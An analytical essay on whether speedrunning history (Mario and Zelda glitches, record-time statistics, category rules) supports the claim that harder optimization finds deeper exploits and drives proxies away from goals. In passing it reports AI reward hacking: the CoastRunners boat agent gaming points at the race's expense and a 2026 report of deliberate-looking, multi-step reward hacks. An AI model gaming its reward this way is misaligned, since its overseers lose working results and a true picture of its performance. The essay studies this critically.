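# What speedrunning does and does not show about stronger optimization finding deeper exploits

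## What is the argument from speedrunning to powerful AI?

Speedrunning means finishing a video game as fast as possible. It took shape in the 1990s, when games such as *Doom* began to track players' times and let them save a run as a small file of inputs that anyone could replay. Speedrun.com, the best-known site for records, now hosts more than 5.4 million runs (Cook, Charity et al., *We Call This Controller Skip*, 2025). Players have worked on some of these games for decades and have found increasingly strange ways to break them. Some writers on AI safety take that history as a small-scale picture of what a powerful optimizer, meaning any process that searches hard for a high score, would do to an imperfectly specified goal.

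A speedrun is one attempt at a game, or a set part of it, under rules agreed on by the speedrunning community (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023). Each set of rules defines a category. In "any%", the runner may reach the ending by any permitted means, including glitches. A "100%" run must complete the game fully, and a "glitchless" run must play it largely as the developers intended. *Super Mario 64*, a 1996 Nintendo game in which Mario collects stars, has separate categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. The 0-star category is possible only because players found ways past doors that are supposed to require stars.

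Human reflexes limit an ordinary speedrun. To avoid that limit, the maker of a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, uses an emulator, a program that imitates the console, to choose the button inputs for every frame. A machine then plays the inputs back. A frame is one step of the game's clock, about a sixtieth of a second on the consoles discussed here. Holden Karnofsky's *Tool-assisted speedrunning* illustrates the labour involved with a run of *Mega Man 2*. Its author worked on it for years and was stuck on one stage for about a year, while players in Japan contributed improvements, one of them worth 12 frames. The finished run beat the previous best by 28.21 seconds. Cook and colleagues stress that people make these runs by hand, without AI search. That may be slightly overstated, since the *Mega Man 2* author mentions fellow players "botting" certain tricks, which means letting a program try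 inputs, though people still decided which tricks were worth the effort.

### One exploit, step by step

In *Super Mario World*, released in 1990 for the Super Nintendo, the player crosses level after level to rescue a princess. The speedrunner SethBling reached the closing credits in 45 seconds without completing a level. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) explains how he did it.

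The trick is possible because a console's memory holds only numbers. Some record the positions of sprites, which are movable objects such as shells or enemies. Others are pointers, which give the address of something else in memory. Nothing in a number shows whether it is a position or a pointer.

SethBling spends most of the run on the first level, jumping and throwing shells until the sprites stand at exact pixel positions. This leaves a pointer of his choosing in memory. He then triggers a flaw in how the game loads sprites, which Forward and colleagues liken to a heap overflow, a common security hole in which a program uses memory outside the section assigned to it. The flaw makes the processor run a "jump to subroutine" instruction, which tells it to continue from another place in the code. The planted pointer sends it to the routine that plays the credits. Runners call the trick a credits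 warp, and by 2020 another runner had cut the time to 41 seconds.

SethBling changed the console's memory only by pressing buttons on the controller, and he broke no rule of his category. He still used an exploit, meaning a way of scoring well on a stated objective that the system's designers did not intend. This definition depends on what the designers intended, regardless of the player's state of mind. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly says that a solution to a test of an AI model can spoil the measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent.

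### Deeper exploits

Exploits differ in how much of the game they break. The essayist Gwern, in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, describes hacking as the habit of looking past a system's surface to the parts underneath. A player sees walls, speed limits and levels in a fixed order. Underneath are bits and memory locations, and at that level there is no such thing as a wall. Somebody has to construct the wall out of operations on numbers, and wherever the construction is incomplete there is a way through. A deeper exploit, then, is one that breaks a lower layer of the system. Four layers are enough for the games in question, and the 237 Mario glitches that Forward and colleagues catalogued include examples of each. (They sorted the glitches by type of programming error; the ordering by depth is a separate matter.)

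The top layer is the intended route. In *Super Mario 64*, players can leave this route with a precise jump off a boundary wall, which takes Mario onto the castle roof before he has the 120 stars he is supposed to need. Jumping works as designed, but the designers put the wall in the wrong place.

Players can also exploit the game's simulated physics, a level deeper than the route. When Mario ends up inside a wall in the first *Super Mario Bros.*, the game corrects the error by moving him backwards until he is out. If the player turns him around just before he enters the wall, the same correction moves him through to the far side, past whole sections of the level.

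Memory comes next, including how it stores numbers. *Super Mario 64* keeps Mario's position as a 32-bit number but converts it to a 16-bit one when it checks for collisions. A 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values, so a position far outside the map wraps round to one inside it, and the game detects solid ground where it drew nothing. Players call these phantom copies of the map parallel universes. Reaching them can take 12 hours of building up speed, so the exploit, though deep, is useless for a fast time. Runners use it instead in challenges that limit button presses.

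The lowest layer is the running code. Arbitrary code execution, or ACE, means using ordinary inputs to make a game run instructions of the player's choosing. The credits warp already reaches this layer, although the routine it calls is Nintendo's own. Later runs went further. At one speedrunning event, a TAS used similar bugs to reprogram *Super Mario World*, while it was running, into Nintendo's 2015 game *Super Mario Maker*. In July 2026, IgorOliveira66X submitted a *Super Mario World* run of two hours and 42 minutes, *Submission #10588*, which lists "takes total control of the game" among its features.

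### From games to proxies

Applying this to AI requires a few more terms. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal they care about. For example, a school may try to raise exam marks because it can't measure learning directly. Goodhart's law is the observation that once people optimize a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the goal. Proxy divergence occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the goal stalls or falls. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its training or test signal without doing the intended task.

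Optimization strength is how hard a process searches for high scores. It can grow through more attempts, better tools or greater ability, and some of these can matter more than others. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues had AI agents built on 2026 language models speedrun ten games. They found that the number of tries an agent had per turn affected the result more than the choice of model did.

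The argument is informal and circulates mostly in forum discussions. Its proponents claim, roughly, that the most convoluted glitches give a sense of what strong optimization looks like, even when the optimizer is only human or slightly better, like a group of clever people achieving what no member could alone. They add that many people who accept that very capable AI is possible still confuse bug-free software with secure software. Software is bug-free, in the everyday sense, if nothing goes wrong in normal operation. It is secure if nothing goes wrong even when someone deliberately tries to force it into the narrow range of states where it would break. *Super Mario World* is close to bug-free in normal play but far from secure. The comparison with security is fair, since Forward and colleagues also find that any% and TAS runners use methods similar to those of people who attack computer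 systems, though the two communities have little contact.

Gwern adds that an optimizer can find exploits without hostile intent. An optimizer that doesn't understand how a system is supposed to work, such as an evolutionary algorithm, performs badly at first. But it has no assumptions about walls and doors to mislead it, so it explores what the system actually permits and, given enough time, finds reward hacks that a knowledgeable person would never have thought to try.

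Other writers who appear to make the same argument use speedrunning for different purposes. Jaime Sevilla's *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021) recommends studying it to understand scientific discovery, AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and the statistics of extreme values. The work that followed examines how record times fall and whether anyone can extrapolate them. The link to misalignment came from a reader, who commented under the post about bots that had taught themselves to cheat. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* continues Sevilla's work and uses the records to help forecast AI performance. Karnofsky uses tool-assisted runs as a metaphor for science, not as a lesson about AI risk. In his metaphor, obsessive people look for "weird edge cases one can exploit" and end up with nuclear power.

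The claim about exploits therefore rests on striking examples, since the people who counted speedruns most carefully were mostly not counting exploits. Fujinuma and colleagues (2026) come closer to the claim by comparing speedrunning to finding new bugs in well-established software, but they use the comparison to argue for testing AI agents on games and say little about danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) addresses the AI half of the argument more directly. It describes many cases from 2026 of reward hacking that looks deliberate, and reports that exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones, than before.

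### Four claims

What sounds like a single thought is really four claims, and a person could accept the early ones and reject the rest.

1. Working systems contain unintended routes that ordinary use does not reveal.
2. More search keeps finding deeper ones.
3. Harder optimization of a proxy therefore takes it further from the goal.
4. Powerful AI will do this in the world, with serious harm.

The existence of hidden routes is the easiest of these to support, and there is a good recent example from the Mario games. A casual player of *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, posted a clip of the game crashing in its final level. According to GamesRadar+, nobody followed it up for several weeks. Then speedrunners noticed that the crash made the game look for code in the wrong places. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) explains that crashes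 are often a sign of an exploitable bug, and this one led to arbitrary code execution. Players then found a similar exploit in the original *Super Mario Bros.*, 40 years after its release.

Ordinary use did produce the crash, but it did not show that the crash could be exploited. The discovery has not transformed the game so far. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* reports that both exploits need frame-perfect inputs and work only on an emulator or the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese version of the hardware with more easily rewritable memory. Kotaku judged that the newer exploit was not yet a game-changing tool for runners.

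A sceptic can reply that old console games are unusually fragile. Forward and colleagues give some support for this, noting that tight memory forced programmers into tricks that are known sources of bugs, and that games try to keep running in bizarre situations where other software would refuse the input or stop. But when they looked briefly at *Super Mario Maker 2*, a 2019 game that shares no code with the early ones, they found similar problems with walls and slopes. The difference that matters most for hidden routes is that Nintendo's cartridges stayed as they were, whereas the owners of a live system can fix each hole when it is found.

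Patching matters even more to the claim that further search keeps finding deeper exploits, because runners build each discovery on earlier ones, and fixing an early exploit would disable the later ones that rely on it. Two other features of games could also undermine this claim. First, games are easy to search because they respond identically to identical inputs, and players can inspect how a game works and restart it freely. Some critics object that runners depend on this kind of knowledge from outside the game. Second, a whole community has searched these games over decades, so it is unclear what a single AI system would find by itself in an afternoon, or whether many copies of it would amount to a community.

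The argument then moves from exploits to a claim about proxies. An any% runner wants a low time and gets one. It isn't obvious that this undermines any goal, other than the designers' goal of having people play through the levels. If breaking a game isn't a case of proxy divergence, then speedrunning supports the first two claims but does not support this one, which needs other support.

There are such grounds, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets them out in a compact form. The setting is a language model that developers train against a reward, itself an estimate drawn from a limited number of human preferences. For a prompt *x* and an answer *z*, write the reward as

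r(x, z) = α q(x, z) + (1 − α) s(x, z)

where *q* is how likely the answer is to be truly acceptable, *s* is some spurious feature that people happened to reward (length, say, or a confident tone), and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned with what matters. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

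Some invented numbers show the effect. Let α be 0.6. Answer A has *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, which gives a reward of 0.62. Answer B is worse but flashier, with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, for a reward of 0.66. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either. Under weak optimization, with λ = 1, it picks B about 51% of the time and the average acceptability of its answers is 0.70. Under stronger optimization, with λ = 0.01, it picks B about 98% of the time and average acceptability drops to 0.51, even though the average reward has risen.

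If answer A has the higher spurious score, however, the same pressure improves the answers. So the damage depends on how the particular proxy's spurious feature varies with true acceptability. The "therefore" in the third claim is too strong, because harder optimization takes a proxy away from its goal only under certain conditions. How often real AI systems meet those conditions is an empirical question. Also, a run cannot take less than zero seconds, which limits how far a runner can push the score, while a proxy outside games may have no such limit.

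The last claim, that powerful AI *will* behave this way and cause serious harm, has every weakness of the others and two more. First, runners look for exploits because finding them is the hobby. An AI system asked to write software or manage a warehouse has no such instruction, and would have to arrive at exploits as a by-product of pursuing its score. Second, an exploit in a game does little damage. A runner who takes total control of *Super Mario World* affects only the console, which can be switched off and on again. An AI system at work acts on things that can't be reset, which makes its exploits more harmful but also harder to find by trial and error.

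## Does the speedrunning record show that more search finds deeper exploits?

Runners have searched some games for decades, so speedrunning should be a good place to check whether more search keeps finding deeper exploits. But leaderboards record times, which don't show how runners achieved them. The most careful study of those times is *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023). It covers every category with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, a total of 25 categories and 1,731 records up to October 2022.

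### How record times fall

Erdil and Sevilla modelled how much each record improves on the one before. If R_t is the t-th record in a category, their model is

log log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β log t + ε

For small improvements, the inner logarithm is roughly the percentage by which the time falls. Leaving aside the random error ε, the equation is then a power law in which the size of an improvement is proportional to the record's number raised to the power β. Each category has its own α and β, but Erdil and Sevilla assume that these values come from bell curves shared by all the categories, so data from categories with long histories help to forecast those with short ones.

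Fitting the model to the first ten records of each category gives an average β of about −1.30, which means that doubling the record number cuts the typical improvement to about 41% of its earlier size. Over the first 50 records, the average is −0.93, so improvements shrink more slowly. That average is too close to −1 to show whether times are heading for zero or for some floor above it. In the 50-record fit, the first improvement in a typical category takes about 8% off the time, the tenth about 1% and the 49th about 0.2%.

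To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of the 1,481 improvements that followed. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts no improvement, which Sevilla's earlier attempts to extrapolate from dates had failed to beat. The average error fell from 0.77% to 0.59%, but on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, it only fell from 3.33% to 3.20%. The gain is statistically solid, since the model does better in almost every case, though its edge over a well-tuned moving average of past improvements could be chance. They also added a simple model of how long runners take to set the next record and forecast times eight weeks ahead, which reduced the error on the second measure from 3.99% to 3.17%.

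A few very large improvements cause most of the error on the stricter measure, and every model that Erdil and Sevilla tried predicted them poorly. Any deep exploits in these data are probably among those improvements. So the model forecasts ordinary progress well but is poor at forecasting the events that matter to the argument about exploits. It does allow for a lot of variation. Where the typical next improvement is 1%, the 95% range runs from about 0.14% to 7%, but much larger improvements are very unlikely under the model.

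Smaller and smaller improvements aren't a sign of exploits in themselves either, because they seem to be typical of record-setting whether or not anyone finds an exploit. Erdil and Sevilla fitted a similar model to error rates on 254 machine learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021, and also found diminishing returns, with a weaker exponent of about −0.57. Most of the researchers behind those results were presumably building better systems, not exploiting flaws in the benchmarks.

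### Effort and the calendar

The number of earlier records predicts the next improvement much better than the date does. Sevilla found this in the discussion under his *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, after readers suggested other ways of plotting the data. When he replaced the date with each record's place in the sequence, the fit improved greatly, and his forecasts for the first time beat a baseline that assumes no change.

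Sevilla explains this by effort. A game gains no records in a year when nobody plays it, but may gain five in a busy month, so the number of records roughly tracks how much work the community has put in. He concluded that the total number of runs is probably what drives progress. This fits the claim that search produces progress, since time alone does little.

Nobody has the total number of runs. Speedrun.com gives totals for a game and not for each category, and many runners submit only their personal bests. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) points out the same problem in athletics, where it is hard to say how often an attempt produces a record without knowing the number of attempts. Sevilla also noticed that a plot against record number shows only how much the record improves once somebody has put in enough effort to beat it, not how much it would improve with a further thousand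 hours of effort. A thousand hours in which nobody beats the record add nothing to the plot, so the data leave out the failed searches that a fair test would need.

The timing of records still suggests that speedrunners' attempts are not random draws from a fixed range of results, like repeated rolls of the same many-sided die. If they were, a record in the best 10% of possible results would take ten attempts on average to beat. The new record would on average be in the best 5%, so beating that one would take 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that, under this assumption, the wait for each new record grows in the long run by a factor of about 2.7. At that rate, the fiftieth record would need something like 10²¹ attempts. Yet all 25 categories have at least 50 records, and the waits between them stay about constant or lengthen slowly.

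Blind repetition would need an impossibly large number of attempts to produce that history over 50 records, so the attempts themselves must get better. Erdil and Sevilla discuss, but are not convinced by, an explanation from models of economic growth in which people search through combinations. A person with N recipes has 2^N possible sets of them to try, so each new recipe doubles the choices. Speedrunning seems similar, because a new trick can combine with all the old ones. They object that this kind of model can fit any record history if you can choose both the range of results and the rate of attempts. I think we can safely conclude only that runners' later attempts differ in kind from their earlier ones.

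### What a record time mixes together

Runs can get faster without anyone finding a new exploit. Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* describes a record in which the runner Kosmic beat his rival Darbian by four frames, or 66 milliseconds. Both used a known trick, the Flagpole Glitch, though on different levels. They entered the last level with identical times, and Kosmic won by playing it better. He practised with save states, which let a player repeat the same few seconds without replaying the rest of the game. Skill, save states and a great deal of repetition contributed to the record, but it involved no obvious discovery.

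Tools and hardware can also cause sudden jumps in records. In 2016 a new trick in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 Nintendo 64 adventure game, helped to cut the record considerably, but runners performed it on the Wii version because it crashed the original console. *Records in stochastic processes* attributes the large jumps in some running and throwing records to changes such as the arrival of blood doping or steroid tests. Someone who saw only the times might mistake such a jump for an improvement in running technique.

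*On the records* (2017), which compares record-setting in sport, games, biology and technology, argues that records alone can hide much of the process that produces them. Its example is marathons, where the results of elite runners who came close to the record give a fuller picture. For speedruns, a reader of Sevilla's analysis suggested a neater solution, which is to plot tool-assisted runs, since these would show mostly the discoveries. Sevilla agreed, and had already listed such a dataset as a possible next step.

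According to TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario Bros*, the fastest tool-assisted run of the original cartridge by the usual route, with warps, takes 4 minutes 57.31 seconds and dates from January 2011. Nobody had beaten it by spring 2026. (The European release has its own, slightly faster run.) Human players kept setting records during those fifteen years, and by June 2026 the record listed in Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)* was six frames short of machine-perfect play. A plot of the human times would therefore show steady progress over a period when the best known route for a perfect player did not improve.

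*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines refinement and discovery separately, using 14 years of contests in which entrants could copy and modify each other's programs. Small changes to the current best entry produced 16 times as many successes as big departures from it. The big departures also varied far more in how well they performed. Over time, the entrants in each contest converged on refining a few good solutions.

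AI agents can get stuck in a similar way. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven agents a slow but working route through a level, 9,498 frames long, and a fixed budget of turns in which to improve it. All seven ended with routes within 12% of the original length. When the agents had to build a route from nothing, five of six models finished between 3.8 and 4.9 times faster than the same model had managed from the slow route. The sixth never reached the goal. The faster routes didn't require a deep exploit, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that more search simply leads to deeper exploits. The agents starting from the slow route spent much of their search polishing it when they would have done better to discard it.

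### A sudden break

Some record histories contain the kind of event the argument depends on, which Erdil and Sevilla call a trend break. Progress slows, and then the times suddenly start falling quickly again. Only a few of their 25 categories show one, and none seems to show two. More elaborate models, in which a category could switch between hidden phases, did no better than their simple one, so they left the breaks for others to study. In a 2021 analysis of 22 categories, Sevilla had described some histories as a series of cascades, each "presumably" set off by a sudden discovery. The hedge is justified because the times don't show which records used a new exploit.

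For *Ocarina of Time*, we do know that a glitch called a credits warp caused the record's sudden fall in 2020. Reid (2026), in *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?*, traces the record from 6 hours 45 minutes in 2003, when many speedrunning communities still discouraged glitches, to about 18 minutes in 2013. It stayed near that time until 2020. Kotaku reported that the runner Torje Amundsen worked for four years to get below 17 minutes. On 3 January 2020, players worked out what a credits warp would require. Soon afterwards, the runner Lozoots used one to cut the record from 16:58 to 13:48, a fall of 19%, and then to 12:59. The record has since dropped to 3 minutes 47 seconds.

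The warp uses a type of bug called use-after-free. When the hero, Link, picks up a rock, the game keeps a reference to the rock's place in memory so that it can update the rock's position as he moves. Normally the game also marks the rock so that it won't be removed while Link is holding it. A camera glitch lets the player pick up the rock without that mark and walk into a new area. The game then deletes the rock but keeps the reference, and continues writing positions into memory that now holds something else. The player moves in a precise way so that this memory holds a hidden fairy's data. The save file's name, which the player chose, supplies further values. When the player next changes area, the game removes the fairy, acts on the altered data and starts the credits.

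This is good evidence that a much deeper exploit can remain in a game after years of hard searching, and that progress before the discovery gives little warning of it. In 2019, after seven years with a flat record, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that there was little room left for improvement. Players also seem to have known about the flaw before they knew how to use it to warp. According to Kotaku, they first used it to change the contents of treasure chests.

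### Super Mario Bros., forty years on

The code-execution exploit in the original *Super Mario Bros.* is harder to interpret, but its makers documented it unusually well, including their failures.

On 13 March 2025, a player called Luigi's Sidekick posted the clip of *The Lost Levels* crashing, according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*. Simplistic6502, who makes tool-assisted runs, came across it on 28 March and looked for the cause. *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) explains what he found. The game has a fixed number of memory slots for enemies, and a long firebar, a rotating chain of flame, needs two of them. If there is no room, the game searches past the end of the slots and writes into the first byte that contains a zero. The first time, that byte is unused. The second time, the game can overwrite the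 identity number of a green turtle, which is zero. The turtle then has a number that matches no enemy. When the game looks up how this enemy should behave, it jumps to a part of memory next to where it stores the controller inputs, and runs the buttons being pressed as instructions.

The team submitted a full run on 1 April, four days after Simplistic6502 saw the clip. In their notes, they also considered the original *Super Mario Bros.*, which has the same programming error, but concluded that none of its levels had a layout that would let the broken enemy appear.

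threecreepio checked anyway, "confident that it was of course not possible". He chose the Famicom Disk System version for two reasons. Interrupt requests, signals that make the processor break off and run a different routine, crash the cartridge version but not the disk one. The disk version also has a different "minus world", a glitched underwater level in which the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies. That list contains many Bowsers, the game's main villain, who also takes up two slots. From April to October 2025 threecreepio tried every combination of enemies he could produce. The right ones were always too far away, or faced the wrong way, and underwater he couldn't stomp on them to move them.

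On Christmas Day a few of the players set up a group chat to go over the dead ends. A harmless rule of the game gave them a way forward. Once a player has finished the game, beetles replace the mushroom-like Goombas, and a beetle turns towards Mario when it lands. By standing in the right place, Mario could lead one to Bowser and fill the last slot. There was still no green turtle to overwrite, and the misplaced write instead changed the number that records whether Mario is standing, jumping or climbing. This made the processor read instructions from the graphics chip.

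That would have looked hopeless to most people, because what the chip returns depends on exactly when the processor reads it. But another player, OnehundredthCoin, had just spent a long time studying this behaviour for an emulator he was writing. He worked out that the processor would often read the height of a nearby squid as its next instruction. He tested all 256 possible values and found about 20 that changed something potentially useful. One of them, which works only if the player is Luigi, alters a single instruction in the code for power-ups. The disk version keeps that code in rewritable memory. After a reset, the next mushroom to rise out of a block sends the processor to the controller inputs, which gives the player control of the game.

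Time Extension reported the result in April 2026, a little over a year after the crash. The run's makers verified it on a real console at least three times, but whether it works depends on how two clocks happen to line up when the machine is switched on, and many older consoles can't do it at all. The 2026 exploit runs code using only the controller. OnehundredthCoin had already run code in the game in 2024, but he did it by writing instructions in *Super Mario Bros. 3* and then swapping cartridges while the console was running, as he described on TASVideos. That run was about five seconds faster than the usual route, but speedrunning rules normally forbid such swaps.

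This discovery is, in one respect, strong evidence that search finds deeper exploits. Perhaps no console game has had more attention, and the people who knew it best had said it couldn't be done. They had judged carefully, but the exploit took a different path from the one they had ruled out. That should trouble anyone who argues that a system is safe because experts have looked and found nothing. However, the discovery also relied on a stranger's crash in a different game and on one person's unusual knowledge of a graphics chip. Forward and colleagues note that glitch hunters seldom use automated bug-finding tools, so forty years of play was a long but unsystematic search.

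The exploit did not save time. HotHardware reports that the shortest route to the ending through code execution takes 5 minutes 15 seconds, well behind normal play. The setup involves finishing the game once, visiting the minus world and resetting, all to skip parts of a game that lasts under five minutes. In *The Lost Levels*, the same programming error does save time. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) used it in *Submission #10211* to beat the fastest ordinary tool-assisted run by 19.25 seconds, or about 4%. In *Ocarina of Time*, a warp of this sort removed most of the run. A deeper exploit therefore doesn't necessarily save more time. The saving depends on how long the exploit takes to set up and how much of the game is left to skip.

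The team's stated goal was "to achieve the impossible", and Kosmic said that the point was mainly the achievement of solving it. A searcher who cared only about the finishing time would have had little reason to spend a year on a route that looked slow from the start. So the case shows what people can find when they look for deep exploits for their own sake, but it is much weaker evidence that optimizing for a score leads to equally deep ones. A defender of the argument could reply that discoveries often become useful later, as the treasure-chest trick in *Ocarina of Time* did, and that this one may too, although it has not so far.

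### Which games people hear about

All of these examples come from famous games, which are a poor sample. Erdil and Sevilla's data includes only categories with at least 50 world records. A game might never reach that number if people searched hard for shortcuts, found none and gave up. Erdil and Sevilla repeated the analysis with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games and got much the same results, but they kept the threshold of 50 records. Popularity probably also depends on what runners find. A spectacular glitch attracts players, who search the game more and find further glitches, so heavily searched games would tend to be badly broken even if extra search were not very productive.

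The same bias affects what people expect deep exploits to do. When alexyweb and colleagues submitted their run of *The Lost Levels*, the TASVideos judge, feos, at first thought it should replace the ordinary record because it was only slightly faster. He explained that runs which glitch straight to the ending had so often saved an enormous amount of time that the saving had begun to seem like a defining feature. The site's staff decided to list the run separately, reasoning that a skip can be major in kind even if it saves little time. Deep exploits that save no time are easy to overlook, and people have less reason to look for them or publish them.

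A proper test would choose games before anyone knew how breakable they were, then record how many hours people had searched each one and how deep the deepest exploit went, including the games where they found nothing. No such dataset seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from periods when players of still-popular games failed to improve on a record. Besides the 2011 run, TASVideos lists tool-assisted records for *Super Mario Bros.* that have stood since 2014 for finishing without warps or running, since 2015 for collecting the most coins and since 2018 for finishing without warps. These records all come from one very well-studied game, so they can't show what happened in the thousands of games that nobody writes articles about.

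Even the successes are fewer than they appear. According to alexyweb and colleagues, the exploit from *The Lost Levels* also works in *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, which has a nearly identical final level. Counting the original game, three games allow code execution, but all three have the same mistake in the same piece of code.

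## Is a broken game a case of a proxy coming apart from a goal?

Goodhart's law is about a number that somebody optimizes in place of what they want, so before calling speedrunning an example, we need to know who wanted what. Showing that longer searches always turn up deeper exploits would not be enough.

### Whose goal?

A speedrunner's goal is a low time, so the time isn't a proxy for something else. When SethBling reached the credits of *Super Mario World* in 45 seconds, he achieved that goal. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, defends roughly this view. He calls speedrunning a "metagame", a new game that players build inside the old one, where the code works like physics rather than a rulebook. On this view, a runner who walks through a wall is like Dick Fosbury, who found a better way to clear the high-jump bar, one the laws of nature had always permitted. The designers' intentions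 don't bind runners, just as an author's wishes don't oblige anyone to read the chapters in order.

A broken game is a weak case of a failed proxy, because the designers never used finishing time as a stand-in for anything. Nintendo, for example, did not judge *Super Mario World* by how quickly people finished it. The designers presumably did want people to play through the levels, so finishing time diverges from what they wanted when a run gets a better time by skipping levels. A school that raises exam marks at the expense of learning is a stronger case, because the school chose to use marks as its measure.

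It is also hard to state a designer's goal precisely enough to measure it. The *Super Mario Bros.* runner Darbian estimated that he had finished the game in fewer than 2% of his 14,000 attempts, or fewer than 280 times. His record is very poor if Nintendo wanted people who start the game to finish it, but probably among the best if Nintendo wanted people to spend time with the game.

Some developers seem to decide what they intended only after players find a bug. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) describes earlier research on a developer with bugs in two of its games. One bug let players get around in-game purchases and gave them an unfair advantage, so the developer patched it. The other let players gather materials with slightly less effort. The developer also sold those materials, but the bug didn't directly replace the purchase, so the developer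 declared it a feature.

That leaves the runners as a community. They want a contest worth entering and watching, and they did choose to score it by time. If speedrunning contains real cases of a proxy diverging from a goal, they are most likely to be found here.

### What a test would need

To test whether a proxy diverges from a goal, someone has to measure both the proxy score P and the goal score G as the optimization strength k increases. They also have to choose the goal measure before looking at the results, because they could find something that got worse in almost any history.

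Leaderboards record P but nothing that corresponds to G, and they give only a rough idea of k because nobody knows the total number of attempts. The record curves that Erdil and Sevilla analysed would look the same whether the communities loved or disliked what their games had become.

Someone could measure G by counting how many levels each record run plays through, or by asking runners every year whether a category is still worth running. But nobody seems to have done this for a whole record history. The available evidence is mostly accounts of what a game was like before and after one exploit.

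### Depth is a different thing from divergence

An invented example shows why the depth of an exploit can't fill the gap. Suppose a game has ten levels that each take six minutes, including half a minute of slow text. The proxy is the number of minutes a player saves compared with normal play. The designer's goal is measured by the number of levels the player plays through.

| Strategy | Layer broken | Minutes saved (proxy) | Levels played (goal) |
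|---|---|---|---|
| Jump over a low wall into the last level | Intended route | 54 | 1 |
| Slip through walls to skip three levels | Simulated physics | 18 | 7 |
| Run code that removes the slow text | Running code | 5 | 10 |

The jump is the shallowest of these tricks, yet it skips nine of the designer's ten levels. Code execution breaks the lowest layer but does no harm to the designer's goal. A player who cares only about minutes saved will pick the jump, so optimizing the proxy does hurt the goal here, but the harm has nothing to do with the trick's depth. If the executed code jumped to the credits instead, as in *Super Mario World*, the deepest trick would be the most damaging.

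Real games also have shallow tricks that skip nearly everything. *Morrowind* is a role-playing game with almost 450 quests and an elaborate fictional history to explore, but when Hemmingsen wrote, the record in its "No Major Glitches" category was 4 minutes and 56 seconds. By contrast, the code-execution exploit in the original *Super Mario Bros.* is very deep but slower than normal play.

The best-known AI example is a shallow exploit that didn't require corrupting the game's memory. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) describes an AI agent that was rewarded for scoring points in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The agent crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players. It did so at the expense of the race, which was what its designers cared about.

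Deeper exploits still widen the range of possible damage. A player who can run any code can produce almost any outcome the console is capable of, including a false score. But how much of that damage an optimizer does depends on what raises its score.

### Categories as repairs

When a time no longer measures what runners care about, they can change the rules of the run. Speed Demos Archive's *What is a speedrun?* separates the limits that a game imposes, such as dying when you fall into a pit, from the limits that players add. It explains that players add categories when, for example, the unrestricted run is uninteresting. Such a category repairs a specification, because it replaces "finish as fast as possible", which permitted runs that people didn't want to do, with a narrower instruction. According to Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks (2021), in *Automating Speedrun Routing*, communities often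 decide their rules by poll, and when a new glitch trivialises a run they may ban it or open a glitchless leaderboard.

The "wrong warp" in *Ocarina of Time*, a forerunner of the 2020 credits warp, led to a repair of this kind. Players found they could use a bottle to alter values in memory and teleport from a portal near the start of the game to one at the very end. The record fell from 46 minutes to 21, and later below 20. MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning* is a lament for the 12 years of discoveries that the new route skipped, which it describes as "destroyed in the single instant of this trick's discovery". If the goal was a rich and difficult contest, the proxy seems to have diverged from that goal, since the best time yet came from a run with much less in it.

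"Destroyed" is too strong, though. Hemmingsen reports that the runners opened a new category without the warp and kept any% as it was. Runners of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* did the same after a glitch that sends the game to its closing credits cut their record from about 53 minutes to 12. Their any% category also stayed active, with a new record set twenty days before Hemmingsen wrote.

He concludes that runners value the community's shared knowledge of a game above individual skill. If so, the warp served their goal, and the proxy did not diverge from it. But runners may always have wanted both speed and a rich contest, and a single leaderboard gave them both until the warp forced them to choose. The evidence fits either account, because nobody had written the goal down beforehand.

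Writing it down is harder than it sounds. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, examines the glitchless rules for *Ocarina of Time*, in which the community admitted that a glitch is hard to define. The community had voted on the matter and published a list of allowed and banned techniques. One hard case is letting the hero die on purpose because the game revives him closer to the next objective. Dying works as the designers intended, but they didn't intend players to use it for travel. Even the glitchless runners ended up with two subcategories, one of which allows some techniques that the other bans.

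Ricksand objects that rules made in this way are arbitrary, since the same run could be a world record one year and against the rules the next. He would instead allow a technique only if it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world, and he accepts that this would disqualify most existing runs. Groß and colleagues reply that speedrunning is inherently arbitrary, and that what is true in a fiction is partly up to the audience. Their reply is probably enough to defend the runners. But even people who knew the game this well could not define "no glitches" and had to use a list instead.

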